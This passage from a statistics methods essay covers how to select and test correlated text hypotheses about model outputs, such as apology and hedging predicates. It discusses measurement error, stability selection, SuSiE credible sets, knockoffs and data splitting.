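| Share of answers with an apology | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
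| Marked as hedged | 47.9% | 44.3% |
| Not marked as hedged | 13.8% | 11.4% |

Model A now seems to apologise more often in both rows, because the hedging column now misses some of the hedging. With 200 answers per model, the leftover gap is only 0.7 standard errors. With 10,000 per model, it would be about 5 standard errors, and the analyst would report a separate effect that doesn't exist.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Hot weather increases both. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 days of data, using people's ratings of the heat instead of thermometer readings. Ice cream sales still significantly predicted deaths in 92% of the simulations when the analysis controlled for these ratings.

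The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects the true value. For a sample of 3,000 with correlations of 0.3 between the variables, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false positive rate of 16% at a reliability of 0.8 and 48% at 0.4, instead of the intended 5%. The rate usually peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Text annotations can easily fall in that range; with the validator errors assumed here, a predicate true of 20% of texts has a reliability of about 0.67.

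Unlike most statistical errors, this one becomes more likely with more texts. More accurate annotation reduces it, as does modeling the measurement error. Perrett (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, found that conventional adjustment for imperfectly measured traits gives biased estimates and misleading uncertainty intervals, and that estimating the measurement errors and the effects together resolved the problem. Doing this for text predicates would require several validators with unrelated errors to annotate at least some of the texts.

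Joint significance is therefore weak evidence that two hypotheses have different meanings. The analyst still has to compare their wordings.

### Testing groups and dropping hypotheses

If the analyst has already formed duplicate groups, the simplest remedy is to test each group as a whole. The chi-squared test worked well for two wordings, but it loses power as a group grows because most of its degrees of freedom correspond to differences between the wordings. With ten wordings that each have a z-score of 4 and pairwise correlations of 0.9, the statistic is 17.6 on ten degrees of freedom, and the p-value rises to 0.06.

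Averaging the ten columns and testing the average gives a z-score of 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.00003. The averaged column can then represent the group in a joint regression with the other groups. Averaging works only if the wordings point in the same direction, since "contains an apology" and "contains no apology" would cancel out.

If the hypotheses are not grouped, the analyst can drop one at a time and refit, just as the algorithm in the previous section replaces only one predicate per round. Dropping one of the two apology wordings returns the other's z-score to 4. Chance largely determines which wording remains, so the report should name the dropped one as an alternative.

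Adding hypotheses one at a time, starting with the strongest, is riskier. Suppose apologising and hedging are unrelated and each has a z-score of 4. A vague third predicate, "sounds tentative", has a correlation of 0.6 with each and no effect of its own. Its marginal z-score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, so the analyst would add it first. The z-scores for apologising and hedging would then drop to 1.4 each, so the analyst would report only the vague predicate. In a regression with all three, the vague predicate has a z-score of 0 and the other two have z-scores of 2.6 each.

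Geneticists keep only the strongest variant in each correlated block, a practice that *Prescreen, Then Subsample* (2026) calls *clumping*. It has the same weakness. If an analyst removed every predicate with a correlation above 0.5 to a stronger one, only "sounds tentative" would again remain.

#### Stability selection

*Stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, repeats a selection method such as the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that the method selects often. This removes predicates chosen because of a few unusual texts.

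When two hypotheses are near-copies, the lasso can split its selections between them, so that each looks less stable than the feature they share. Suppose it selects only "contains an apology" in 50 of 100 random halves of the data, only "says sorry" in 45, and both in five. Their selection rates are 55% and 50%, so neither passes a threshold of 80%, even though the lasso selected at least one of them every time. Counting how often the lasso selects any member of a group solves this problem, but the analyst has to form the groups first.

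### Credible sets

When two wordings have nearly the same column, the data can support the claim that one of them matters without showing which. In *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) developed SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), a method that reports this uncertainty directly. They designed it for genetic variants, which are often correlated above 0.99 with their neighbours.

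SuSiE starts from a model in which exactly one variable has an effect. Each variable then gets a probability of being that one, based on how well it explains the outcome alone. The probability is roughly proportional to exp(*z*²/2). Suppose three apology wordings have these z-scores, and the other predicates in the list have z-scores near zero:

| Predicate | z-score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
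| contains an apology | 4.0 | 64% |
| says sorry | 3.8 | 29% |
| expresses regret | 3.4 | 7% |

A 95% *credible set* has at least a 95% probability of containing a variable with an effect. The program adds variables from most to least probable until their total reaches 95%. The first two wordings total only 93%, so the set contains all three.

To allow for several effects, the analyst chooses a maximum number, such as ten. The program fits one effect at a time, after subtracting the others' average predictions from the outcome, and repeats this until the estimates barely change. Each effect has its own probabilities and credible set. If the data had two identical columns about apologies and another identical pair about hedging, SuSiE would, given enough data, return two sets of two wordings, with a probability of about 50% for each wording.

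Repeated fitting can also correct an early mistake. Like "sounds tentative", the variable with the strongest marginal result in one of Wang and colleagues' simulations had no effect of its own but was correlated with two variables that did. It appeared in a credible set after the first round. By the tenth round, the program had replaced that set with two others, each containing one of the two variables that had an effect.

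If the maximum number of effects exceeds the number of real effects, the extra sets usually contain many unrelated variables. SuSiE discards any set in which some pair of variables has an absolute correlation below 0.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but most sets in their simulations had a minimum correlation either above 0.95 or below 0.05.

Analysts should read the sets before the individual probabilities. If ten wordings have identical columns, each gets a probability of only about 10%, so a rule that keeps wordings above 50% would discard the whole finding.

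#### Comparison with testing a tree

Wang and colleagues compared SuSiE with a method that tests a tree of variables from broad groups to narrow ones. They used real genetic data with at least 1,000 variants per dataset and simulated the effects. The table shows the share of true effects that each method captured in a reported set, and the median set size.

| True effects | Captured by SuSiE | Captured by tree | SuSiE set size | Tree set size |
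|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 52% | 39% | 6 | 34 |
| 5 | 37% | 24% | 7 | 54 |

A tree-based method can report only the groups in its tree. If the tree joins "says sorry" with "expresses regret" at the lowest level, the method can't report that the effect belongs to either "contains an apology" or "says sorry". It has to report a group of all three.

Between 90% and 98% of SuSiE's 95% sets contained a true effect. This coverage is good but not guaranteed, since any set reported in data with no real effects would be false.

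#### Using SuSiE with text hypotheses

*Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) shows that SuSiE can run on the z-scores from the marginal tests, the correlations between the variables and the sample size. If all of these come from the same data, the results match those from the full dataset. SuSiE assumes a linear regression, which Wang and colleagues consider adequate for yes-or-no outcomes when the effects are small. For very large differences between collections, a logistic version would be safer.

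The probabilities can be overconfident about wording. In an example from Zou and colleagues, two variables with z-scores of 6 and 7 get probabilities of 0.2% and 99.8%, and the credible set contains only the second. If the two were paraphrases, this would show that the second column fits the labels better, perhaps because the validator found its wording easier to apply, but the first wording could still be correct.

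Annotation errors can also split one finding into two sets. In a very large sample, two noisily annotated paraphrases each add information, as in the Yelp regression, so SuSiE may treat them as separate effects. Geneticists have seen overlapping sets for other reasons. *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* reports that SuSiE sometimes returned sets whose variants were highly correlated with variants in another set. The researchers reduced the maximum number of effects until no two sets contained variants with a squared correlation above 0.1, then tested the leading variant from each set in a joint regression. An analyst of text hypotheses could do the same and compare the wordings across sets.

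The fitting procedure can also get stuck on a poor solution, especially when two effects partly cancel each other out. Zou and colleagues found a case where it returned three sets, two of them false. To fix this, they remove the variables in one set, refit, then put them back and refit again. They keep the new solution if it fits better. In that case, this method found the two true effects.

### Knockoffs

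*Knockoffs* are imitation columns that help an analyst estimate how many selections are false. Each imitation has the same correlations with the other columns as its original does, but no link to the outcome beyond what the real columns explain. The analyst fits one model to the real and imitation columns together and subtracts each imitation's importance from that of its original.

For a predicate that adds nothing, the original and the imitation are equally likely to win. The number of imitations that win by a large margin therefore indicates how many useless originals do. The analyst reports the originals that win by at least a margin *t*, choosing the smallest *t* for which

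(1 + imitations that win by at least *t*) / (originals that win by at least *t*) ≤ *q*

where *q* is the target false discovery rate. If 30 originals and two imitations win by at least *t*, the estimate is 3/30, or 10%. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% requires at least ten discoveries. In a list of 20 hypotheses with six real effects, the method would usually report nothing.

Near-copies cause a more basic problem. The imitation of "contains an apology" must correlate with "says sorry" as strongly as the original does. If the two real columns are almost identical, the imitation must therefore closely resemble both, and the original can hardly score higher than it.

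A common construction gives every standardised column the same correlation with its imitation. That correlation can be no lower than 1 minus twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For two columns with a correlation of 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, so each imitation has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. If the two columns have a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is 0.98. Because the construction uses one value for all columns, a single pair of near-copies weakens the test for every hypothesis in the list.

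Moderate correlation can cause trouble too. *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (Spector and Janson, 2020) proves that the standard approach, which makes imitations as different as possible from their originals, can have no power even in very simple settings, because the model can sometimes reconstruct a real variable's effect from the imitations. Choosing imitations that make this reconstruction difficult greatly increased power in many of the paper's simulations. But no choice of imitation can separate two identical columns, so exact paraphrases have to be grouped first.

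#### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features from a small language model, Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. From 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active and measured them on 4,096 sentences. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512.

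Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the guarantee limits only the average share of false discoveries, so the share in this list could exceed 10%. The guarantee also requires imitations that reproduce the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which doesn't fit autoencoder features well because they are often exactly zero. It wouldn't fit columns of 0s and 1s either.

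The paper also concludes that the 383 unselected features are noise or misleading correlations. Some probably are, but a useful feature could also go unselected because another of the 512 nearly duplicates it. Enkhbayar did not describe the features in words, so the number of distinct concepts among the 129 selected features is unknown.

### Separate data for selection and testing

Every selection method in this section favours predicates that happen to fit the data at hand. Suppose an analyst starts with 1,000 features that are unrelated to each other or to the outcome and selects the 20 with the smallest p-values. On the same texts, all 20 will have p-values of about 0.02 or less, and two or three will pass the 0.0025 threshold. On new texts, the expected number that pass is 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05.

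The analyst should therefore use the exploration half of the data to run the lasso, drop hypotheses or choose representatives, and use the validation half only for the final tests. SuSiE accounts for uncertainty about which variables to select, but it still has to be run on texts the proposer hasn't seen. The two halves also must not overlap. Movva and colleagues used headlines from experiments that sometimes reused the same headline, so they made sure that no headline appeared in both the training and the test data.

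*Selective inference* corrects p-values for the fact that the same data were used to select the variables, but it doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. Wang and colleagues point out that the method takes the selected variables as given. If the lasso picks the wrong one of two identical columns, selective inference can still give that column a tiny p-value.

Splitting a small dataset leaves fewer texts for testing, and joint regression in its ordinary form needs more texts than predicates. Carlson avoided both problems in the study of 758 survey respondents and 5,420 concepts. The concepts came from an autoencoder trained beforehand on other text, so the survey answers didn't influence the choice of hypotheses, and Carlson could use all the answers for testing. But Carlson tested each concept on its own, so a concept could pass without adding anything to the others.
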